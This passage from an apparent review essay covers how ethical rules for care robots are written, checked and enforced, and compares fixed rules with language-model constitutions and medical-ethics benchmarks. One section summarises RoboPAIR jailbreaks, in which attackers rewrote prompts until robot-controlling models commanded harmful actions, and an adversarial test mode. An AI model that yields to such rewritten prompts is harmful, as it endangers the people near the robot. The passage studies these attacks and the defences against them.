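On this reading, the second exception counts only if the first one holds. This is harmless in the curtain example, because a distressed resident who is dressed gets her curtains opened anyway. But as Calinescu and colleagues describe the rule language, the outermost true exception decides the response, apparently whether or not the earlier ones hold.

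The difference matters for the robot that coaches patients with diabetes. It shows an idle patient the next exercise, with exceptions for too few repetitions, for a patient it has already encouraged and for a physical problem, in that order. De Sanctis and colleagues programmed the exceptions as a chain, following Troquard and colleagues. A patient who finishes every repetition but hurts his knee does not trigger the first exception, so the robot never reaches the third and shows him the next exercise. On the other reading, it would suspend the session and alert a nurse.

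De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid unnecessary interruptions and to distinguish injuries from a lack of motivation. Still, a nurse who read the rule would probably not expect this result. Their mealtime rule has a similar problem. Its last exception alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the chain reaches it only if the patient is in REM sleep.

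### A patient who refuses medicine

Townsend and colleagues apply the method to a case in which a robot tells a patient her medicine is due and she refuses it. Preventing harm is a reason to insist, and respect for autonomy is a reason to accept her answer. Under their rules, the robot's response depends on whether the medicine is critical to her health and how soon she needs it.

| Medicine | Default | Exception |
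|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as insulin or an asthma inhaler | Give it and call support within a minute | If it is less urgent, such as an antibiotic, give it and call support within two hours |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin tablet | Do not give it, and count the refusal | After 10 refusals in a row, call support and restart the count |

Townsend and colleagues map the decision on a "decision ladder", a diagram from the psychology of work that separates automatic skills, stored rules and knowledge-based reasoning. The robot can respond to the timer, remind the patient and apply the rules, but doctors, nurses, carers and patients make the moral choices. They decide whether autonomy or the prevention of harm comes first in each situation. The paper recommends that they choose as if they did not know which position they would occupy and might turn out to be the patient. It leaves collecting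 their views to future work, so the priorities in the table are only illustrative.

The rules changed when the researchers turned them into code. In the prose version, the robot waits two hours before giving a critical medicine of low or moderate urgency. The coded version tells it to give the medicine *within* two hours, so it may do so immediately. The code also limits the two-hour period to medicines of low urgency, so a patient who refuses one of moderate urgency gets one minute instead. These differences are easy to fix once noticed, but a lawyer who had approved the prose would have approved different rules from those in the code.

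The rule also has no term for capacity, which is more serious. Under English law, a competent adult who understands what will happen without insulin may refuse it, but the rule requires the robot to administer it anyway. A patient who refuses her vitamins because she believes they are poison can refuse them ten times before anyone hears about it. MedEthEx handles nearly the same dilemma by assessing how autonomous the refusal is, and it never forces treatment. A safer rule for critical medicines, which would need no new sensor, would have the robot call support at once, keep offering the medicine, and leave any decision to override the refusal to staff.

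Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that anyone has found every defeater. Capacity seems to be one that they missed.

### The rule that blocked an emergency call

The TIAGo robot that helps with cooking shows how a program can find such a gap. Calinescu and colleagues give three of its rules, which in plain words are:

- **R1:** At mealtime, tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
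- **R2:** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

R3 was meant to protect autonomy, using assent as a proxy. But an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot's reading for assent, "humanAssents", is false, and R3 forbids the call for the person who needs it most.

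A satisfiability checker can expose this fault. It takes a set of logical statements and searches for a situation that makes all of them true together. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, describe how to use one on SLEEC rules. Their tool first removes each "unless" by moving its content into the conditions. R3 then becomes two statements:

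1. If a person is on the floor and assents, the robot calls within 4 minutes.
2. If a person is on the floor and does not assent, the robot does not call within 4 minutes.

People also have to specify what the robot must be able to do. Here, it must be able to call help in time for an unresponsive person on the floor, and an unresponsive person does not assent. The checker finds no sequence of events that satisfies all of these conditions, because the second statement forbids the call that the robot's purpose requires. It therefore reports that the rules are "over-restrictive", with a proof that traces the conflict to the exception in R3. The rules would have passed the check if nobody had listed the case of the unconscious person.

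*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) defines four other faults that the tool can find. A rule has a *vacuous conflict* if triggering it always leads to some rule being broken, and a *situational conflict* if this happens only in some circumstances. A rule is *redundant* if removing it would not allow the robot to do anything new. A set of rules is *insufficient* if the robot can obey all of them and still do something that people have listed as harmful.

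Such faults are common. In nine case studies, Feng and colleagues had ethicists, lawyers, psychologists, engineers and others write 233 rules, and the checks found 62 problems, about one for every four rules. Kolyakov and colleagues also report 233 rules but count 40 problems. Their improved tool shows people only the readings relevant to a conflict. The old one listed 15 or 21, and nobody had used more than three of them. All four people who tried both versions resolved problems faster with the new one, though each worked on different cases with each version.

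TIAGo's rules also contain a situational conflict. Suppose someone falls and does not assent to a call, and then the smoke alarm sounds. R2 requires the call that R3 forbids. The paper is inconsistent about how long R3 blocks the call, giving 4 minutes in the rule itself but 3 in the text on the repair. If the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call by minute *s* + 2. The robot is therefore unable to obey both rules only if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes with a 4-minute block, or in the first minute with a 3-minute block. If the alarm sounds later, R3 can delay the call, but the robot can still meet R2's deadline.

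Calinescu and colleagues fixed both faults with one new version of R3. The robot calls within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case it holds off calling for 1 minute. To check the new condition, "userResponsive", the robot needs an added capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. The robot can now call when the person is unconscious, and the one-minute block always leaves time for the smoke-alarm call.

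However, the shorter block applies to every fall, with or without smoke. If a man slips, is unhurt and wants no ambulance, the robot is now forbidden to call one for only one minute, instead of four. After that, the rules neither require a call nor forbid it. An exemption for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict without weakening his refusal.

The paper also seems to reintroduce the original fault. It says the program that enforces the new R3 prevents the call unless the person assents or something more important, such as a smoke alarm, intervenes. This is probably a slip in the wording, but a program built from that sentence would again block the call for a person lying unconscious on the floor.

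Suppose a woman falls and hits her head. She answers the robot but does not know where she is, and she tells it not to call. Because she is responsive and does not assent, the repaired rule forbids the robot to call for a minute and does not require it to call afterwards. Like the medicine rules, it has no condition about capacity to decide. A designer could add a third condition, so that the ban applies only when there is no reason to doubt her capacity. Robots cannot yet judge capacity reliably, but a blow to the head is a good enough reason for doubt.

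Much of the trouble comes from the proxy "does not assent", which covers a clear refusal, a confused refusal and silence. If the exception had required an expressed refusal, an unconscious person would never have met it, and the robot would not have needed "userResponsive". A confused refusal would still have needed a separate condition.

### Checking the robot's design

Even if the rules are consistent, the robot's design may break them. Engineers can test for this with model checking. They describe the robot as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. A program then explores every sequence of events that the description allows, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of them. If a sequence breaks a rule, the program returns it as a counterexample.

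Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a TIAGo design that gave priority to finishing the current task. The checker returned a sequence in which the robot announces the meal, starts to fetch ingredients and detects a person on the floor. It abandons the ingredients three minutes later, then takes two more minutes to get the person's assent and make the call. The call comes five minutes after the fall, which the model counts as five "tock" units. R3 allows four minutes, so the engineers have to change the design to make a fall interrupt the cooking.

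A design that always called after exactly four minutes would pass. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the unconscious patient's chance of survival falls by 0.03 each minute, so this permitted delay could still lower it by 0.12. People have to decide whether the deadline is short enough, because the checker can prove only that the robot meets it.

Consequence engines, an earlier approach, show the same limit more clearly. A consequence engine simulates each action open to the robot, predicts the results for everyone, and keeps the actions least harmful to humans, without using rules for particular situations. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an experiment by Winfield's group in which small robots played people walking towards a hole, and a rescuer robot could divert them by moving into their path. The group suggested scoring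 a safe outcome 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. With one person in danger, the rescuer succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs, both in 9%, and neither in about 42%, so adding a second person seems to have made it worse at saving either.

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine as a program they could check. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four possible outcomes, which makes 65,536 cases. They proved that it never selects an action that leaves a human in the hole unless every other action does too. But when they put the engine in a robot on a simulated five-by-five grid, one of the two humans still had about a 72% chance of falling in. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, which put the hole between it and that human.

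The proof and the poor result are compatible because the engine looks only one action ahead. It can choose the best option at each step and still end up with only bad options. It also ranks humans above robots but does not rank one human above another, and Dennis and colleagues point out that someone else has to supply the ethical priorities.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

A proof about a model may not hold for the physical robot, because the robot's software can change and its surroundings can differ from the model. Runtime enforcement adds a separate program that monitors the robot while it works and intervenes when a rule applies. In the system of De Sanctis and colleagues, this program receives conditions such as "the user is exercising", works out what the robot's nine rules require, and sends the result to the robot, which carries it out before anything else it had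 planned. If staff ask for a rule to be changed, nobody has to rewrite the rest of the robot's software.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it gave the expected response every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is negligible even in an emergency. Troquard and colleagues proved that working out what a set of SLEEC rules requires is coNP-complete, which means it can be very hard in the worst case. In the tests by De Sanctis and colleagues, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it usually stayed below 300 milliseconds for up to about 300 clauses, far more than the nine rules contain.

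The perfect score does not account for detector errors, because the test program supplied the conditions directly. The expected responses also relied on the same reading of "unless" as the system, so if a test had included the patient who finishes his repetitions and hurts his knee, showing him the next exercise would have counted as correct. De Sanctis and colleagues also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, but that prototype cannot yet enforce time limits, so it could not carry out an instruction such as "gently wake the patient within five minutes, otherwise alert the nurse".

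Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews and found them generally correct. One proposed a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold medical data when a patient has not consented. Two thought this protected autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement. All four were computing academics who had published on SLEEC rules, and a physiotherapist or a nurse would have been better placed to say what should happen to the patient with the sore knee.

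### Rules with degrees

Conditions such as "undressed", "highly distressed" and "responsive" are matters of degree, and a rule that treats them as true or false has to set a cutoff. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. A user might give a dress the value 1, a nightgown or robe 0.8, trousers 0.5, a shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1, and set 0.8 as the threshold for being dressed. A shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, which is enough. A shirt and socks add up to only 0.5, even with extra pairs of socks, so the robot keeps the curtains closed.

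Assadi and Inverardi also replace "unless" with a chain of "if", "else if" and "else". If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; otherwise, if she is not highly distressed, it keeps them closed; otherwise, it opens them. The chain reads less naturally but has only one meaning.

The degrees still depend on somebody's choices. Assadi and Inverardi estimate distress from age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. For a 40-year-old, they count a heart rate of 90 to 153 as medium and only one above 180 as high. Those limits would suit someone exercising, since 180 is the usual estimate of the maximum heart rate at that age. A patient lying in bed with a heart rate of 150 would count as medium, although a triage nurse would reconsider anything above 100.

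*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) returns to the patient who refuses her medicine. The robot rates the risk from the severity of her illness and her mental condition. At low risk it accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later, and at high risk it tries again immediately. Unlike the rules of Townsend and colleagues, these rules take some account of the patient's state of mind, and they never lead to forced treatment.

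Dyoub and Lisi first turned the rules into a Petri net, a diagram of conditions and the steps that connect them. They searched it for gaps, contradictions, loops and duplicates, and found none. They then compared the rules with a reference model based on the judgement of medical experts. Unlike the reference model, the robot's rules left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine and a rule that depended on those consequences. Under its original rules, the robot would have accepted a refusal whenever the immediate risk was low, even if going without the medicine would do serious harm later.

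After they added the missing parts, one of two numerical tests still failed. The rules supported "try again later" to a degree of 0.64, and the experts required more than 0.70. (The calculation leaves out the certainty factor of the last rule. With it, the figure would be about 0.51.)

The first evaluation is verification and the second is validation. Verification can prove that rules do not contradict one another, or that a design obeys them, but not that the rules are right or complete, because it takes as given both the rules and the list of what the robot must and must not do. Validation can reveal what is missing only if the people who build the reference have thought of it.

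### A rule set for the two patients

The rules below are for a care home, where staff are already responsible for both patients. No tool has checked the rules and no robot has run them, but a reader can work through them by hand.

1. When a person may be in danger, call staff within 10 seconds.
2. When two people need help, set off within 10 seconds towards the one who would lose more by waiting, unless that person has validly refused the treatment, in which case set off towards the other.
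3. On reaching a patient, give first aid until staff take over, unless the patient objects, in which case stop and leave the dressing within reach, unless a valid advance refusal covers the first aid, in which case stay with the patient but do not treat.
4. When a patient demands to go first, explain that help will come, unless the patient reports a new symptom, in which case estimate the urgency of both patients again.

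In the original case, the robot calls staff, goes to the unconscious patient and presses on the wound. Silence is not an objection, so the first exception in rule 3 does not apply. The robot can explain the delay to the man as it moves. Rule 1 has no exception for assent, so the fault in TIAGo's R3 cannot occur.

Under these rules, as under the earlier consent procedure, the robot treating the confused woman with a cut arm stops, leaves the dressing and waits for staff. It does not have to judge her capacity, because it would stop for a valid refusal too.

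Rule 3 fails when an unconscious patient is alone and has a valid advance refusal that covers the first aid. If the exceptions form a chain, as in the translation by Troquard and colleagues, the robot checks the second exception only if the patient objects. An unconscious patient cannot object, so the robot treats them against their refusal. On the other reading of "unless", the robot does not treat them. The safest repair is to put the refusal first, in the style of Assadi and Inverardi: if a valid refusal covers the first aid, the robot does not treat; otherwise, if the patient objects, it stops; otherwise, it treats.

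A situational conflict appears if the man collapses while the robot is pressing on the other patient's wound. He may now have more to lose by waiting, so rule 2 requires the robot to go to him, while rule 3 requires it to stay until staff take over. A checker could find this conflict, but people would have to settle it. They might let the robot leave only if the man would lose more by waiting than the first patient would lose when it let go. They would also have to stop it from switching back and forth between the patients as its estimates changed, or it might save neither.

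The checks would not reveal an error in how the robot measures who "would lose more by waiting", because a checker treats that phrase only as a label for whatever reading the robot supplies. Suppose a programmer implements it as "responds least". The robot still goes to the right patient in the original case. In the earlier variant, where the unconscious patient has little chance either way and the man has an internal injury, the robot wrongly goes to the unconscious patient, yet the rules still pass every check.

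## Language models as the decision-maker

Newer robots use language models to converse and plan, so a designer can give them ethical guidance in ordinary sentences, much as a care home instructs a new member of staff. A programmer does not first have to turn a phrase such as "would lose more by waiting" into something measurable. This makes the guidance easier to write, but it is harder to predict how the robot will apply it.

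### From a spoken request to a movement

Google DeepMind's latest robot system divides work between two models, as Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. A reasoning model talks with people, observes the room and plans the steps. A second model turns each step, together with the camera image, into motor commands. The reasoning model tracks progress and corrects the plan if a step fails. Ordinary code connects the parts by assembling the model's input text and calling tools. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

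Suppose a resident points to the unconscious patient and says, "Can you help him?" The harness adds the request to a prompt that contains the camera image and the care home's instructions. The reasoning model might return the plan "call staff, go to the man on the floor, press a dressing onto the wound", and the second model would then move the robot's wheels and arms.

A designer can add ethical guidance at several points along this path. The simplest way is to put an instruction in the prompt, such as "respect refusals". The designer can also put a constitution there, which is a longer set of written principles. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, so that its behaviour changes even without guidance in the prompt. A filter outside the model can check each proposed action before the robot carries it out.

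No robot should yet use this system to treat patients. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the reasoning model's documentation, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare. The model can also stop the robot when a person comes too close. That is sensible in a workshop, but a robot has to be close to a patient to press on a wound.

### Constitutions for robots

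Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write constitutions from imagined accidents. One model looked at an ordinary picture of a home or office and proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edited the picture to match. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. The researchers merged these rules into constitutions and had a model look for situations in which a rule failed and amend the rule. For instance, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which might stop it from performing life-saving surgery. The amendment told the robot to minimise harm instead.

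Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test the constitutions. They had a model judge whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation and compared its answer with human judgements. They also ran an adversary mode, in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people.

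| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two-line "Good Person" text, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is an average of the two modes. In normal mode, the best constitution overall added only about four points to the model's unaided judgement, and a two-line text did slightly better. Even that gain may be overstated, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The long constitution is mainly useful as protection against a model that someone has corrupted. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before using it, but this one runs to about 300,000 characters, so few care homes would read it through.

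One of the shorter generated constitutions has 64 rules, including "I should communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions." Read literally, this rule stops the robot from treating the unconscious patient, just as a rule about assent stopped the TIAGo robot from calling an ambulance. Another rule prioritizes people's safety and well-being, so a model with common sense would probably treat the patient anyway. But models can lack common sense. In a live demonstration, the researchers' system objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

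*MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how existing ethical texts affect language models' answers to 400 medical dilemmas. Ten open models answered each dilemma under four conditions: with no ethical text, with the American Medical Association's principles, with World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI, and with a short "first, do no harm" prompt. Other models scored the answers from 0 to 2 on the four principles of medical ethics. Eight of the ten models got their best overall score with the WHO text. With that text, the score of one small model, MiMo-7B, rose from 1.52 to 1.71, but that of another, Llama-3-8B, fell from 1.57 to 1.25. The average score was 1.65 with the "do no harm" prompt and 1.66 with no ethical text.

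A constitution's effect depends on the model, so a designer cannot judge it just by reading it. Yang and colleagues recommend trying several constitutions on each model, and found that testing on 30 dilemmas usually identified the same best one as testing on all 400. Most of the models they tested are small and some are now old, but a robot that must work offline may need a small model. Answers score higher when they discuss risks, fairness and the patient's preferences, so a higher score does not show that a robot would choose the right patient.

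### Patient autonomy against benefit

Forced choices give more direct evidence of what a model prioritizes. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must choose between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily and discharging them. Twelve models answered every dilemma ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each once.

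The researchers marked whether each option promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or neither (0). Subtracting one option's marks from the other's gives a difference d for each principle. They then looked for the weights w that best explain the probability p of choosing the first option:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = wA·dA + wB·dB + wN·dN + wJ·dJ

A further step converts the weights for autonomy (A), beneficence (B), non-maleficence (N) and justice (J) into shares that add up to 100%. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7%. Eight models were no further from the group's profile than individual physicians were. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

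These shares make the differences look larger than they are in practice. Suppose a model gives beneficence 40% and autonomy 10%. Under the paper's conversion, the two weights then differ by 0.262 × ln 4, or about 0.36. If one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, the other does the reverse, and nothing else differs, the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2 × 0.36 ≈ −0.73

so p is about 0.33. The model would side with autonomy in roughly a third of such dilemmas, although autonomy has only a quarter of beneficence's share. The shares also depend on the marks. When other physicians marked the options again, only six of the twelve models kept the same top principle, though the models furthest from the physicians remained largely the same.

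The ranking of the principles differs in other tests. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) found that most models did best on autonomy and justice and worst on beneficence, often putting a patient's wishes or fairness ahead of the best medical outcome. In the MedConstBench dilemmas, beneficence scored highest before any constitution was added. The tests used different models and different measures. The choice of measure matters because a model can write well about autonomy and then recommend the option that overrides it. For a robot, forced choices seem more relevant because they come closest to what it would do.

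Every dilemma by Chandak and colleagues states what the patient or a surrogate wants, but a robot with an unconscious patient may have to act without knowing this. These findings therefore don't show what a model would do in that case.

### Reasoning before and after the choice

One advantage of a language model over a bare score is that people can ask it to explain itself. But in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found that it matters whether a model reasons before choosing or chooses first and then gives reasons. They tested both orders on 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. The groups varied in size and in the people's age, gender, fitness and social status.

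When the groups differed in size, the researchers scored the choices from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger). The average was 0.79 for models that reasoned first and 0.64 for models that chose first. Models appealed to outcomes more than to duties, only slightly in reasoning written before the choice but much more in explanations written afterwards. The earlier reasoning also predicted the choice better than the later explanations did. A nurse who asks a robot afterwards why it went to the wrong patient may therefore get a plausible explanation that has little to do with the decision.

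Fine-tuning Tülu 3 70B, an open model, on people's preferences between answers also raised its score for saving the larger group from 0.80 to 0.88. Samway and colleagues think the preference data may contain a bias towards saving more people. A care-robot developer who fine-tuned a model to be agreeable might similarly, and unintentionally, teach it to give in to demanding patients.

Reasoning before acting takes time, and the room changes while the model reasons. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models that process images and language in simulated streets. The models completed a similar share of tasks whether the street kept moving while they reasoned (94.1%) or was static (91.3%), but they had 12.3 times as many collisions when it kept moving. In the hardest setting, only 0.7% of episodes ended without a safety event.

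A care robot has more time to decide than a vehicle in traffic, so a few seconds of reasoning are worthwhile if they help it better choose which patient to help. The robot should call staff before it starts reasoning, and a separate, faster system should keep it from running into people.

### Matching a chosen medic: In the Moment

If experts disagree about a triage decision, a designer can try to make the model decide as a particular expert would. In 2022, DARPA began a programme on this called In the Moment. Its *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) gives the example of two experienced military leaders who face the same situation and make different choices. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) explains that the programme also set out to measure how closely an algorithm matches a trusted person, and to use that score to decide how far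 to trust the algorithm.

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues published 62 triage scenarios labelled with six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, which means treating people according to what they deserve. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and someone who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unadjusted model treats the thief first because of his injuries, but when moral desert is set high, it first treats the person who tried to stop him.

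Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one contractor's system, in which the language model only rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute. Simple arithmetic then selects the option whose rating is closest to the chosen medic's score. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the model rates "thief first" at 0.2 for moral desert and "thief second" at 0.8. For a medic who scores 0.9, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so the system puts the thief second. For a medic who scores 0.3, the distances are 0.1 and 0.5, so it puts the thief first.

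*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the latest results. They measured the attributes of 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and showed them decisions by matched and unmatched systems. Given a choice between a matched system and the baseline, the participants delegated to the matched one 85% of the time, which is the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase. That phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber defence.

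The link between matching and trust was much weaker. The correlations were 0.22 when the system matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so matching accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. People may prefer whichever of two systems matches them more closely without having much confidence in either. British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025 and learned only afterwards that an AI had made the decisions. As of March 2026, the analysis was still to come, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*.

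Even a strong link would not mean that the decisions were good. One attribute in the programme is how far a medic favours patients from their own unit, and a medic who does so might well trust a system that does the same. Matching makes most sense when both choices are defensible, such as when deciding whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current one. In the original two-patient case, however, every principle that considers the patients' medical condition puts the unconscious patient first, so a setting that let a nurse's irritation with demanding patients change the order would make the robot worse.

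### Commands a robot should refuse

A model that controls a robot also has to recognise instructions that nobody should carry out. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues found in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* that language models mostly rated it acceptable for a robot to take away someone's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane. In a care home, a visitor who meant no harm might ask the robot to clear the floor, and the robot might remove a resident's cane, leaving them unable to reach the toilet.

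Some people will try to get past a model's safeguards. Sermanet and colleagues describe earlier experiments, called RoboPAIR, in which attackers rewrote their prompts until every model they tried commanded a harmful action. To test whether a second model could catch such commands, Sermanet and colleagues gave it seven from a self-driving car, including hitting a pedestrian and ignoring a stop sign. With no constitution or special prompting, it caught five of the seven (71.4%). It caught all seven when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned that the situation was real. With some constitutions, it still caught only five, even with both additions. The result is encouraging, but with only seven situations, one more catch raises the rate by 14 points.

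The second model could do this because it had an image of the road. Sermanet and colleagues left out the RoboPAIR tests that had no images, because a robot that relies only on what people tell it can be fooled no matter what constitution it follows. The conscious man could fool the robot without any technical skill by saying that the other patient is only asleep. If the robot has not looked at the other patient, even a perfectly ethical model will go to the conscious man.

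### A test with the two patients

The two-patient case could be used to test a language model. The tester would keep the medical facts fixed, change one other detail at a time, and compare the robot's choice with the right one. Only some of these details should change the decision.

| Detail | Versions | Correct effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | Unconscious patient first; man first | None |
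| What the man says | Asks politely; insists; reports chest pain | None for insistence; chest pain requires a new estimate of his urgency |
| Unconscious patient's age | 45; 90 | None |
| Advance refusal, checked by a clinician | None; transfusions only; the first aid itself | A transfusion refusal changes nothing; a refusal of the first aid sends the robot to the man |

Age should make no difference here, because the unconscious patient loses far more by waiting at either age. But a model might still react to age. In experiments by Samway and colleagues, models gave more outcome-based reasons in dilemmas about age than in those about gender, fitness or social status.

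There are 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations, so running each one ten times would take 360 runs. If the robot made a random mistake in 1% of runs, the test would have about a 97% chance of revealing at least one. But if it made mistakes in only one combination, such as a 90-year-old with a transfusion refusal and an insistent man, and in only 10% of its runs, the test would have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of missing the fault.

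Chandak and colleagues tested how changes in wording affect the decisions of three leading models. Paraphrasing the morally relevant sentences changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, compared with 3% when the researchers only repeated the question. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23%. They take this difference as a sign that the models respond more to meaning than to wording. But most decisions stayed the same after the reversal, which would be alarming if the reversed detail were a patient's refusal. Their dilemmas were closely balanced, so wording should matter less in the choice between the two patients, where the medical difference is large.

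The tester should also record under-triage (judging a patient's condition less urgent than it is). A test that only offers two defensible options cannot measure it, because neither answer is wrong. A robot that correctly goes to the bleeding patient might still dismiss the man's chest pain as just another complaint.

### Compared with explicit rules

A language model's main advantage is that it can respond to situations nobody foresaw. The hand-written rules for the two patients conflicted when the man collapsed while the robot was pressing on the other patient's wound. A model might notice a visitor in the doorway and ask her to hold the dressing, which a designer probably wouldn't have written a rule for.

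Rules are more consistent than models, since a program given the same facts always returns the same action. Models come fairly close. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. Yet the physicians were often divided, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas neither option got more than 70% of their votes. Patients in a hospital with several doctors might get a second opinion, but a thousand robots running one model would repeat the same contested judgement.

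A rule also gives a more dependable explanation, because an engineer can trace which condition produced the action. In the same study, the models' explanations included most of the relevant principles on both sides. That may help a nurse understand the dilemma, but it does not show what caused the model's choice.

The widest gap is in checking the rules. Developers cannot apply model checking or satisfiability checking to a constitution that a language model interprets, because the meaning of its rules depends on the model. They can only test a sample of the model's decisions, and they must test again after every update because the same text can affect models differently. The WHO text that improved one model made another much worse.

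### Combining a model with fixed rules

A designer can keep some of both advantages by letting the model interpret the scene while fixed rules limit what the robot does. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends that limits on force and speed, emergency stops and permissions operate below the model, so that safety never depends on the model's judgement alone. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) calls for monitoring while the robot works and a safe fallback action.

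The case for such limits is strong because models have been poor at obeying physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether a model follows the safety constraints for a particular robot body. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30% of these constraints when it also had to reason about physics and images. Parada reports that DeepMind's 2026 reasoning model is the company's best yet at following safety constraints. Even so, a fixed limit on how hard the arm can press is simple to build and does not depend on how the model interprets an instruction.

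For the two patients, the model could fill in a short form recording who responds, who is bleeding, what each person has said and how certain each entry is. Fixed rules would then determine who is treated first and what treatment is permitted. If the man describes chest pain in an unusual way, such as "there's an elephant sitting on me", the model can record possible chest pain, which a list of keywords would miss. The rules can still be checked as before because their only input is the completed form.

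The form can still be wrong. If the model records "asleep" for the unconscious patient, the rules will send the robot to the man. The designer should let the model raise a patient's urgency on weak evidence but require a separate check, such as whether the patient responds to speech and touch, before anything lowers it. Refusals need an even stricter check, because the man might say, "She doesn't want any treatment", and a model could record this as her refusal. The system should fill in that part of the form only from the patient's own words or a document that a clinician has already checked.

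A filter that can only block actions is not enough either. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body, although they have not built the full system. Suppose the main model chooses to bring the conscious man a glass of water. That instruction harms nobody and breaks no limit on force, so the filter would allow it while the other patient bleeds. Stopping the robot would also satisfy every limit on movement. The fixed rules must be able to require actions as well as forbid them, as runtime enforcement can. At a minimum, they should make the robot call staff and check any unresponsive person, whatever the model has planned.

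## Whether ethical principles can be turned into rules at all

Every design so far, including a language model limited by fixed rules, needs someone to turn a principle such as "respect autonomy" into instructions, numbers or judged cases. Four arguments from moral philosophy suggest that doing so changes the principle or leaves part of it out. Some of these arguments barely affect the two-patient case, where it is fairly clear whom to help first, but they matter more when the patients' needs are closer in urgency or their wishes are harder to interpret.

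### A principle does not settle how to apply it

The principle "respect autonomy" does not specify how long a robot should wait for an answer, or how close it may come to someone who has not invited it. A designer has to supply these details, and each is a further value judgement. Adding a second rule about how to apply the principle does not solve the problem, because that rule also needs interpreting. Several incompatible rules fit the same principle, which philosophers call underdetermination.

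For the Delft University of Technology thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) joined a Dutch robotics company and tried to turn values from care work into instructions for how a TIAGo robot should move along corridors. Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that they used the same words for different things. To the nurses, attentiveness meant reading a patient's body, while to the engineers it meant a sensor detecting something. One nurse recognised responsiveness when patients started talking back, and one engineer recognised it when a button clicked.

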